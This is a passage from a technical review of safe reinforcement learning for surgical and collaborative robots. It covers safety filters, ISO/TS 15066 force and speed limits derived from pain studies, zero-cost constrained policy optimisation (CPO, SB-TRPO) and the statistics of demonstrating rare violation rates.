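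In a simulated running task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties for interventions made the trained policy safer but reduced its reward. A policy that avoids every intervention may stay farther from the vessel than the task requires.

Training with a filter also keeps the robot out of states that the finished system will never reach, and prevents runs from ending in a crash. The Lyapunov and barrier review reports that this reduces the training data needed by 30% to 60% on two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and following a car. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also use the filter to choose starting states. If the filter cannot find a safe sequence of actions from a proposed state, they draw another one. A tip that starts 1 mm from the vessel at 20 mm/s would fail this check because no policy could keep it safe.

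If engineers add the filter only after training, the robot no longer responds to the policy's commands as it did in training. The policy may keep commanding motion past a limit while the filter keeps blocking it, which produces a jerky motion called chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small quadrotor. A policy trained without a filter followed its path poorly once they added one, while a policy trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately. Near tissue, chattering would cause repeated small jolts where the instrument most needs to move gently.

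Adding a filter only after training can still help. Chen and colleagues added their MPC layer to a trained policy, and at a low weight it reduced the number of steps the guidewire needed. When they raised the weight above 0.5, the success rate fell from 70% to 40%, which they attribute to the layer overriding the strategy the policy had learned.

A policy that always trains with a safety filter can come to depend on it. For example, it may steer straight at a blood vessel because the filter has always turned it away, which would be dangerous if the filter lost track of the vessel's position. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept this dependence because their filter stays on during use. They add that penalising the policy when the filter corrects it reduces the dependence, since the policy then learns to propose safe actions itself.

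## Which harms need an absolute limit, and where the numbers come from

Before engineers can combine penalties with forbidden regions, someone has to decide which harms to penalize, which to forbid, and what number marks the boundary. Researchers disagree about whether any harm deserves an absolute limit, and many of the numbers are based on little evidence.

### Whether any harm has an acceptable rate

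Wagner and colleagues hold that no rate of catastrophic failure is acceptable. The strongest argument for this view is that, under a limit on the failure rate, the best policy often uses the whole allowance, because taking more risk earns more reward. If the limit is one puncture in 200 runs, the trained robot will puncture vessels to save time, and the patient gains nothing from the time saved. A surgeon who knows that one operation in 200 may go wrong has not agreed to puncture vessels for speed.

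The opposing view starts from the fact that all physical work carries some risk. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask whether a system with a small chance of harm can count as safe. They point out that a robot could avoid all unsafe behaviour by staying switched off, and that a person can still run into a stationary robot. They explain that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats a robot as safe if it works within limits that reduce risk to an acceptable level.

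Machine-safety rules limit the rate of dangerous failures but do not require it to be zero. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives "performance level d" as the default for the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed. This level permits just under one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, a robot that runs for 2,000 hours a year would lose the protection about once in 500 years, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would lose it about 20 times a year. Most of those failures would injure nobody.

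A complete ban on a harm is harder to defend when the outcome is uncertain. Every insertion of an instrument carries some chance of perforation, so a rule against any chance of perforation forbids the operation. Supporters of absolute limits can reply that a hard constraint only has to hold for a stated range of conditions, such as breathing that moves the vessel by up to 5 mm. But whoever chooses 5 mm instead of 8 mm accepts the probability that a patient's breathing will move the vessel farther.

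Much of the dispute comes from treating two decisions as one. A designer decides what the policy may trade for reward, while a regulator decides how often the protection may fail. A blood vessel can be off limits to the policy however much reward is at stake, even though engineers know that their sensors and brakes sometimes fail. Accepting the risk of those failures does not justify letting the optimiser risk harming the vessel for more reward.

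Bruising shows that severity alone does not determine whether a harm needs an absolute limit. A patient may accept some bruised tissue as part of an operation, so a budget for each run is reasonable. A factory worker receives no treatment in return for a bruise, and the rule there is stricter. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, explain that ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, allows no injury from unintended contact, not even a slight one.

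Perforation is the clearest case for a limit that the policy can't trade for reward, because the damage can be severe and the robot can't undo it. The limit still has to be defined for specific structures, since a biopsy needle is meant to pierce tissue.

Collision with a bystander also needs a strict limit, but the robot cannot prevent all contact when a person can walk into its arm. It can control its own speed and force, and the industrial limits apply to those.

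### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. A robot can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, so engineers convert the force into a speed. Zanella and colleagues set out the steps. A part of the robot with effective mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ and hits a body part with effective mass $m_H$. The tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness $k$. At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses move together, and the energy stored in the spring is

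$$\frac12\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}.$$

If $F_{\max}$ is the highest permitted force, the highest permitted speed is

$$v_{\max}=F_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{m_R+m_H}{k\,m_R m_H}}.$$

For the face, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg. With these values, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg could move at up to about 0.14 m/s. If the person's head is against a wall, it cannot recoil, so $m_H$ is effectively infinite and the maximum speed falls to about 0.075 m/s.

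Zanella and colleagues note that the specification leaves this clamped case out of the formula. The specification changes the force limit instead, allowing at least twice as much force in an impact shorter than half a second as in sustained contact. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), for example, tested brief collisions with a simulated arm against a limit of 280 N.

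The permitted speed also depends on the tool's shape. Engineers can calculate $F_{\max}$ by multiplying a pressure limit by the contact area, so doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed, while using a narrow gripper lowers it.

The robot's effective mass is harder to determine because it depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. The specification approximates it as half the moving mass plus the payload. Zanella and colleagues warn that this is often too cautious, but that in some poses the true value is higher and the calculated speed limit is unsafe. In those poses, a policy could obey the limit at every step and still hit someone too hard.

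### What the pain studies measured

The pressure limits for pinching come from a University of Mainz study in which 100 healthy adults reported when slowly increasing pressure began to hurt. Behrens and colleagues call most of the other limits preliminary because ISO estimated them from unverified data in the literature.

To replace those estimates, they tested 112 working-age adults. For pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod against the body until the volunteer signalled slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves beside it. No test caused an injury. The limits they propose for blunt contact include the following.

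| Body part | Pinching | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 70 N |
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Forearm muscle | 100 N | 170 N |
| Thigh | 140 N | 200 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |

Each limit is the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, adjusted where necessary to a workforce that is 70% male, so about three in four people would feel pain at the limit. The existing ISO limits for pinching with a semi-sharp edge use the same percentile. In Behrens and colleagues' statistical model, a forearm limit that hurts only one person in ten would be about 42 N instead of 100 N. A controller can enforce 100 N at every step, but choosing that limit means deciding how many people may feel pain.

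Pain limits leave a margin before injury. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. Behrens and colleagues expect pain limits to make robots slow, and call for debate on whether future standards should also base limits on the onset of injury.

Studies also disagree about when pain begins. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz method with a control group of 11 people. On average, the Mainz pressure thresholds were 2.8 times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz threshold was 335 N/cm², compared with 49 N/cm² in the control group. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, the average force at which pain began ranged from 24 to 107 N across 29 body parts, and individuals varied widely.

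The allowance for impacts is also an average. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* puts the pain threshold for impacts at about twice the threshold for pinching, which supports the ISO factor of two. Behrens and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.8 for blunt contact, but the ratio was as low as 1.1 for some body parts, where doubling the limit would allow too much force.

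### Who the standards cover in 2026

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, includes these limits unchanged. It puts them in an annex labelled "informative", which means they are guidance, not requirements (ISO, 2025). The standard also drops the term "collaborative robot" and applies "collaborative" only to complete applications, because a robot that is safe on its own may become dangerous once it holds a knife.

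IBF Solutions reports that the European Union listed the standard under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow it can now presume they meet the directive's safety requirements on the points it covers. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

The standard covers working adults in places with no public access or only restricted access. It excludes medical and healthcare uses. It therefore does not cover a child in a shop or a visitor in a hospital corridor. The pain studies also did not test children.

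Standards for humanoid robots are less advanced. BSI, the British standards body, says the industrial-robot standards do not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for personal-care robots does not address industrial settings. Two-legged robots add another danger because they may fall when they lose power. ISO is developing a standard for self-balancing industrial robots, but the standard is still a committee draft and does not cover places open to the public.

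ISO lists a revised standard for service robots at home and at work as a final draft in the approval phase. It will replace the 2014 standard for personal-care robots. None of five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots had been published, according to a guide that Le Fil Robotique reported on in September 2026.

China is developing standards faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China has approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, covering areas that include safety.

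### Forces inside the body

Surgery has no comparable table of limits by body part. Researchers can press on a volunteer's arm until it begins to hurt, but they can't ethically press on a patient's artery until it tears. They rely instead on animal tissue, cadavers or forces recorded during operations, none of which directly gives the breaking point of living human tissue.

The limits in the studies described earlier differ by a factor of 500. The filter for retinal peeling used 20 mN, the proposed threshold for vessel rupture was 1.5 N, and the ultrasound robot had a limit of 10 N. These numbers do not rank the tissues by strength, because the tools were different. On a flat wire tip 0.4 mm across, 1.5 N produces a pressure of about 1,200 N/cm², while 10 N spread over an ultrasound probe with a contact area of 5 cm² produces only 2 N/cm².

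The patient and the procedure change the limit as well. Disease can weaken a vessel wall, so a force that is harmless in one patient may tear tissue in another. A retractor that holds tissue for many minutes can cut off its blood supply at a force that would be harmless in a brief touch. A force limit for a surgical policy should therefore state the tool, the tissue and the duration of contact.

### What regulators ask of a surgical robot

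Medical regulation mostly requires manufacturers to justify their own limits. Under ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer must estimate how severe and how probable each harm is, reduce the risk, and judge the remaining risk against criteria set in advance. IEC 62304 covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. Neither standard specifies whether to use a cost limit or a safety filter.

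This approach accepts some remaining risk but still allows strict limits. A manufacturer could present a no-go region as a way of reducing risk, then estimate how often a scan error or failed sensor would defeat it. An average cost measured in simulation would be weaker support because it gives little information about how severe the worst runs were.

Regulators have cleared robots with some autonomy, though mostly for narrow tasks. Shahid and colleagues cite a review of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% only assisted the surgeon. Three reached "conditional autonomy", which is level 3 on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5, and none went higher.

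Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise specified changes to AI software in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. A retrained policy could be approved this way, but the guidance does not certify reinforcement learning as a method.

### How a no-go region gets its boundary

To draw a region from a scan, a specialist or a computer program first outlines the vessel on each image. Software then fits a shape to the outline, such as a cylinder. Staff align the scan with the robot's coordinates by matching landmarks that appear in both, a step known as registration. Finally, the engineer enlarges the shape by a margin $m$. For a spherical region with centre $x_c$ and radius $\rho$, the tip at position $x$ must satisfy

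$$\|x-x_c\|\ge \rho+m.$$

The margin has to cover the errors in these steps. Suppose the outline has a typical error of 0.5 mm, registration 1 mm, and the robot's measurement of its own tip 0.5 mm. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, their combined standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2+0.5^2}\approx 1.22\ \text{mm}.$$

With a 2 mm margin, the vessel wall would lie outside the protected region, on the side facing the tip, in about 5% of cases. A 3.7 mm margin would reduce that to about 0.1%. But if a tumour lies 3 mm from the vessel, the wider margin would stop the robot from reaching the tumour's edge. Movement during the operation adds to the error.

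A surgeon can also mark the region where the robot may work, rather than the regions it must avoid. Shahid and colleagues describe the AquaBeam system, which removes prostate tissue according to a treatment plan that the surgeon defines. A permitted region protects any structure outside it, including a vessel that nobody thought to mark, which a list of no-go regions would leave unprotected.

### Learning a limit from people

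Some limits are hard to write down, such as how firmly an experienced surgeon would pull on inflamed tissue. A program can try to infer them from demonstrations. If an expert repeatedly passes up a faster route, the program treats this as evidence of a constraint. But the expert may have avoided that route for another reason or out of habit.

A limit inferred from data is also subject to sampling error. The thrombectomy researchers set their force penalty to begin just above the highest force in their demonstrations. If 20 demonstrations come from the same distribution, the next one has about a 5% chance of exceeding their highest force. Collecting more demonstrations tends to raise the limit, and one careless demonstration can raise it too far. Even if experts never enter a region in 100 operations, the true rate of entry could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

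Comparisons are cheaper to collect than expert demonstrations. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost from people who see two runs, choose the safer one and label each run safe or unsafe. The standard Bradley–Terry model assigns each run $\tau$ an estimated cost $\hat C(\tau)$ and predicts that a person will prefer run 1 with probability

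$$\mathbb{P}(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau_1)-\hat C(\tau_2)}} .$$

The model can rank every run correctly and still underestimate the average cost. Suppose the limit is 20, nine runs have a cost of 10 each and one has a cost of 200. The true average is 29, over the limit. If the model estimates the bad run at 30, its ranking and safety labels are all correct, but its average is 12 and the policy appears safe. Li and colleagues argue that this often happens, because one collision can lead to others, which gives a few runs very high costs.

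Their remedy is a "dead zone". The model sets the boundary between safe and unsafe runs at an estimated cost of zero, and training normally pushes the estimates for unsafe runs above it. Li and colleagues push them above a higher value $\delta$ by using the loss

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau)-\delta)}} .$$

For an unsafe run with an estimated cost of 1, a $\delta$ of 1 raises the upward push from about 0.27 to 0.50. As the policy learns, people label small batches of new runs, and the algorithm adjusts $\delta$ to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the labelled share.

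Li and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks whose true costs they knew. The table shows the average true cost on the three navigation tasks. RLSF is an earlier method that learns from feedback on short segments of runs.

| Task and limit | Training with the true cost | Dead-zone method | Standard preference model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
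| Push, 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| Button, 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 4.26 |

The dead-zone method's average cost ended below the limit on all six tasks, while the standard model's ended above it on five. RLSF's cost was always within the limit, but its learned policies were too cautious. On the Goal task, RLSF earned a reward of 5.78, compared with 23.41 for the dead-zone method.

Collecting new labels during training mattered. When the researchers learned the cost only from data collected in advance, the average true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both above the limit, because the policy had moved into situations that the earlier data covered poorly.

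Li and colleagues assume that the labels contain no mistakes or inconsistencies, but two surgeons may disagree about whether the same pull was safe. The learned constraint also limits only the average cost. It is better suited to limiting pressure on tissue, where people find the right amount hard to specify, than to protecting a blood vessel, which a surgeon can outline on a scan.

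## Whether an average limit of zero amounts to a hard constraint

A limit on average cost can protect a blood vessel only when the limit is zero. If entering the vessel has a positive cost and no cost is negative, a policy with an expected cost of exactly zero has no chance of entering it. Wagner and colleagues use this fact to try to enforce absolute prohibitions with ordinary CMDP methods. The equivalence is mathematically exact, but training algorithms behave differently at a limit of zero, and no test can show that an average is exactly zero.

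### The equivalence on paper

Let $Z=\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$ be the discounted cost of a run. Suppose that at step $t$ a policy has probability $q$ of a cost of at least $k$, where $k$ is positive. No other step can subtract from the total, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \ge \gamma^t k\,q .$$

If $\mathbb{E}[Z]=0$, then $q$ must be zero. The same argument works for every step and for $k = 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on, which together cover every possible violation. There are countably many of these events and each has probability zero, so the probability that the policy ever violates the constraint is also zero. The converse holds because a run without violations has zero cost.

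Discounting does not weaken this result, because even a late violation keeps a weight above zero.

The proof needs cost to be non-negative. Suppose a designer adds a credit of 0.01 for every run without a violation and a cost of 1 for every puncture. A policy that punctures the vessel in about one run in 100 then has an average cost of zero.

The equivalence with a hard constraint also fails for any positive limit, because such a limit at best bounds the probability of a violation. If the expected cost is estimated in a simulator, it covers only the anatomy that the simulator can generate.

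### A multiplier that can only rise

With a limit of zero, the usual update can never lower the Lagrange multiplier, which is one reason researchers use the epigraph form. Suppose the first 100 policies spend an average of five steps inside the vessel and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. The multiplier then rises by 50 and cannot fall, even if a more skilful policy would need a weight of only 10. Wagner and colleagues say that performance therefore depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because a small one can permit unsafe behaviour and a large one can make the policy permanently too cautious.

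*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) measured the effect on a task in which a simulated car drives past hazards to a goal. With a cost budget of zero, it compared an exact limit with limits that allow a tiny excess, which lets the multiplier fall again when violations stop.

| Tolerance | Reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.000001 | 26.2 | 1.5 |
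| 0.0001 | 28.4 | 1.8 |

None of the three reached zero cost, and all were far above the tolerances. The tolerance let the multiplier fall again after early increases, which doubled the reward and roughly doubled the cost.

There may also be no correct value for the multiplier to reach. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) uses a standard bound. If some policy $\bar\pi$ stays below the limit by an amount $\xi$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limit, then the best multiplier satisfies

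$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

At a limit of zero, $\xi$ is zero and the bound gives no information. Suppose that accepting a puncture probability of $q$ earns the instrument $20\sqrt{q}$ in extra reward, so the reward rises fastest when $q$ is near zero. The multiplier that holds the probability at $d$ is then $10/\sqrt{d}$. It is 100 for a limit of one in a hundred and 10,000 for one in a million, and no finite value is enough for a limit of zero. A finite multiplier is enough when risk comes only in fixed amounts. In the earlier example of two routes, any multiplier above 200 rules out the fast one.

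*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves more generally that learning from samples cannot ensure zero violation in some decision problems where no policy stays strictly below the limit.

Raising the multiplier has no effect if the policy learns from a cost estimate that misses the unsafe actions. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes a single-decision problem in which the multiplier grows without limit while the policy stays unsafe. The estimated cost of the unsafe action is zero, so the penalty for it stays at zero however large the multiplier becomes.

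Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a heat pump with a limit of zero on departures from a comfortable temperature range. The temperature could start outside the range and the system had no cooling, so some violation was unavoidable. The multiplier reached its ceiling of 100 in all ten training runs, and from then on the limit acted as a fixed penalty with a weight of 100 rather than as a hard constraint.

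### How CPO can settle for a poor policy

With a limit of zero, CPO can take nothing but recovery steps throughout training, and these reduce cost but ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues demonstrate this problem with a two-decision example. In the first state, action $a$ leads to a second state and action $b$ avoids it. In the second state, $a$ causes a violation and $b$ does not. The best policy takes $a$ and then $b$, which earns a discounted reward of $\gamma$ at no cost.

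Suppose the instrument can either approach the target or not, and if it approaches, it then turns either towards the vessel or away from it. Approaching earns a reward of 1. An untrained policy approaches with probability $p=0.5$ and then turns towards the vessel with probability $q=0.5$, so it punctures the vessel in $pq = 25\%$ of runs.

The recovery step makes $pq$ as small as the trust region allows. With a trust region of 0.01, the size used in the paper's experiments, and no discounting, it can lower $p$ only to about 0.45 and $q$ only to about 0.40. The puncture rate falls to 18% because the robot turns away from the vessel more often and approaches the target less often.

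CPO cannot undo the second change. Suppose an update raised $p$ while lowering $q$. Lowering $q$ by the same amount and leaving $p$ unchanged would give a lower cost and stay closer to the current policy, so CPO would make that update instead. The policy also never reaches a cost of exactly zero, because ruling out an action makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite. CPO therefore stays in recovery forever. The puncture rate can fall toward zero, but the robot never approaches its target more than half the time, and its reward never exceeds half of the best possible.

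A common remedy for sampling error is to tighten the limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a margin large enough to cover estimation error keeps the true constraint satisfied with high probability. A limit of zero leaves no room for a margin, since expected cost cannot be negative, but *AutoCost* (2023) tests negative limits anyway. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1.0, but lost much of its task performance. Because a negative limit can never be met, CPO keeps trying to reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved the same with negative limits as with a limit of zero.

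### Asking for part of the available reduction

SB-TRPO, short for Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, removes the separate recovery phase. Wagner and colleagues released it in December 2025 and later revised it. At each update, let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region around the current policy $\pi_k$. The update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta .$$

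The safety bias $\beta$ is the fraction of the largest available cost reduction that the update must achieve. With $\beta=1$, the method becomes CPO. With a smaller $\beta$, the update can use the rest of the trust region to improve reward.

In the example, the largest available reduction in punctures is about 7 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.75$, the update must achieve about 5.2 of those points, which it can do by lowering $q$ to about 0.38 while raising $p$ to about 0.52. Punctures fall to just under 20%, a slightly smaller drop than under CPO, but the robot now approaches its target more often and is learning the turn that makes the approach safe.

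A neural network cannot solve this problem exactly, so the practical algorithm calculates the best step for reward, $\Delta_r$, and the best step for reducing cost, $\Delta_c$, and mixes them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c .$$

It uses the smallest weight $\mu$ on the cost step that achieves the required reduction in cost. If the reward step would raise cost by 0.5 and the cost step would lower it by 2, then $\beta=0.75$ requires a reduction of 1.5, so $\mu=(0.5+1.5)/(0.5+2)=0.8$. If the reward step already lowers cost by enough, $\mu$ is zero.

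The main theorem applies to the exact update in a decision process with finitely many states and actions. For $0 < \beta \le 1$, expected cost converges to the lowest value any policy can achieve. If $\beta < 1$, reward also converges to the highest value among policies with that lowest cost. So when a zero-cost policy exists, SB-TRPO approaches zero cost without getting stuck as CPO does.

The theorem describes a limit that training approaches but never reaches. The argument about infinite divergence also applies to SB-TRPO, so if the first policy gives every action some probability, every later policy keeps some probability of any violation the robot can reach. The theorem also assumes a finite setting, so it does not cover an instrument with continuous positions and speeds. For the practical algorithm, Wagner and colleagues prove only that a small enough step reduces cost, and that it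 does not reduce reward if the cost step does not conflict with the reward gradient. This proof assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a limited number of runs.

### The comparison on Safety Gymnasium

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on seven simulated tasks. In five of them, a small robot or car had to circle an area, push a box or reach a goal without hitting hazards or leaving a boundary. In the other two, a hopping robot and a swimming robot had to obey speed limits. They compared SB-TRPO with ten existing methods, all with a cost limit of zero, and trained each method five times per task for 20 million steps. SB-TRPO used $\beta=0.75$ throughout.

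They report the share of episodes without a violation and a "safe reward", which counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero. The table shows one of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. FOCOPS solves almost the same update problem as CPO in a different way, and the two Lagrangian methods use the ordinary multiplier.

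| Method | Car Circle: clean episodes | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Goal: clean episodes | Point Goal: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 0.54 | 88% | −2.2 |
| FOCOPS | 96% | 8.1 | 34% | 2.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned almost eight times as much safe reward. Videos showed the CPO car moving back and forth near the centre instead of driving round the circle. On Point Goal, CPO's reward was negative, which means the robot tended to move away from its goal. In both cases, CPO's safety came largely from not attempting the task, as in the example with two decisions. Measurements on Car Circle support this explanation, since most of CPO's updates did nothing to increase reward or worked against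 it.

SB-TRPO was not better on every task. On the hopping task, CPO and FOCOPS also completed about 100% of episodes without a violation, and they earned as much reward or slightly more. SB-TRPO's 100% on that task is rounded, because its average cost was slightly above zero, at 0.00028.

In Point Goal, 32% of SB-TRPO's episodes had a violation. The average cost over all episodes was 18, so the episodes with a violation must have averaged about 56. This result is far from a hard constraint, and a robot with that record could not work next to a person.

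Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and noisy estimates. On Point Goal, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so near misses give no warning. Each update uses a batch of 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If a policy violates the constraint in 1% of episodes, about 82% of batches contain no violation. The estimated cost gradient is then zero and SB-TRPO optimises reward alone, which may lead the robot back towards the hazard. On Car Circle, policies that had almost stopped violating the limit sometimes started again for a while, because the update, unlike reachability methods, does not measure how close a policy is to breaking it.

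Results from Moghimi and Ávila Pires also vary by task. With a budget of zero, their method's average cost rounded to 0.0 on three of six speed-limit tasks but ranged from 0.1 to 3.4 across all sixteen navigation tasks.

### What changed when the limit rose to 15

To see how much the limit mattered, Wagner and colleagues retrained four existing methods with a cost limit of 15 on four tasks. The table gives the share of clean episodes for three of those tasks. RCPO is another method that uses a multiplier.

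| Method | Car Circle, limit 0 → 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 → 15 | Swimmer, limit 0 → 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 99% → 54% | 86% → 69% | 99% → 0.1% |
| C-TRPO | 97% → 69% | 88% → 66% | 97% → 0.9% |
| RCPO | 90% → 61% | 85% → 71% | 67% → 0% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 44% | 79% → 82% | 33% → 0% |

The swimmer broke its speed limit in nearly every episode. An average limit of 15 permits this, since a robot can exceed the speed limit for 15 steps of every episode and still comply. Such a policy would be far worse for a blood vessel than one trained with a limit of zero, even though the second policy also has violations.

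Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the higher limit reduced safety without substantially improving reward. Their Car Circle figures for CPO and C-TRPO do not fit this conclusion. CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, although about half of CPO's episodes and a third of C-TRPO's counted as zero. A limit of 15 got both methods out of the recovery phase.

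On Point Goal, the higher limit also brought two older methods close to SB-TRPO. C-TRPO had 66% clean episodes with a safe reward of 1.2, and RCPO had 71% with 1.0, compared with SB-TRPO's 68% and 1.6. These differences are within the variation between training runs. SB-TRPO has a clear advantage on Car Circle and Swimmer, where it combined high safety with useful reward, but on Point Goal it may mostly have reached a similar balance of safety and reward in a different way.

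Engineers don't have to tune a limit of zero, but in SB-TRPO they still have to choose $\beta$, which affects how many violations remain. In theory, any $\beta$ below 1 leads to the same result, but in the experiments higher values produced safer policies with less reward. When the researchers estimated advantages with a learned critic and kept $\beta$ at 0.75, the share of clean episodes on Point Goal fell from 68% to 51% and safe reward rose from 1.6 to 5.0. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 brought the figures back to 69% and 1.7.

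### What zero observed violations can show

A trained policy that completes every test without a violation may still have a positive true expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that measuring an expected cost exactly would take infinitely many runs.

If a policy violates its constraint in a fraction $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, it completes $n$ clean runs in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

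$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30, as a caution when a report gives a zero complication rate.

| Clean runs | Violation rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
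| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A real robot that completes ten trials without a violation could still violate the constraint in one run out of four. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of testing, which must be repeated if the policy is retrained.

Lower confidence requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a violation support a violation rate below 5% at 90% confidence, whereas 95% confidence takes 59. A single violation in the sample raises the number of runs needed to show a rate below one in a thousand at 95% confidence from 3,000 to about 4,700.

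Engineers can invalidate the calculation by retraining after each failed test. A policy that violates its constraint in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of completing ten trials without a violation. If each retrained policy is no better than the last, an engineer who runs up to three of these tests has a 72% chance of accepting one of the policies.

The runs also have to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. If 3,000 simulated runs use only ten vessel shapes, and the shape mostly determines whether the instrument hits the vessel, the runs provide an amount of evidence about new patients closer to that of ten independent trials than of 3,000.

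Winkler, Smith and Fryback object in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the upper bound is not an estimate of the actual rate. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the trials with prior knowledge, and warn that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a new robot with 20 clean trials has an upper bound of 14%, but that does not make it 14 times as dangerous as a robot with one violation in 100 trials. Their approach still requires a judgement about prior knowledge. Even two standard ways of representing ignorance give different average rates after ten clean trials, 8.3% and 4.5%.

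Prior knowledge, for example from a verified policy or a tested safety filter, may justify more confidence than the clean runs alone. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the robot is in use.

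## Whether guarantees hold around moving people and deforming tissue

Safeguards that operate while the robot is in use can come with a proof, which test runs can't provide, however many succeed. But the proof covers only a model of the robot and its surroundings. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, says that formal shields can provide guarantees "for modeled robotic systems under explicit assumptions". A patient or a factory worker may not stay within those assumptions.

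### How a guarantee can fail

The model of the robot's own motion may be wrong, for example because the cables that drive a surgical instrument stretch under load. Sensor readings and commands may arrive late. The no-go region may be in the wrong place from the start, or may become wrong when the patient breathes or the instrument pulls on the tissue. The model may leave out part of the tool, such as the shaft behind the tip.

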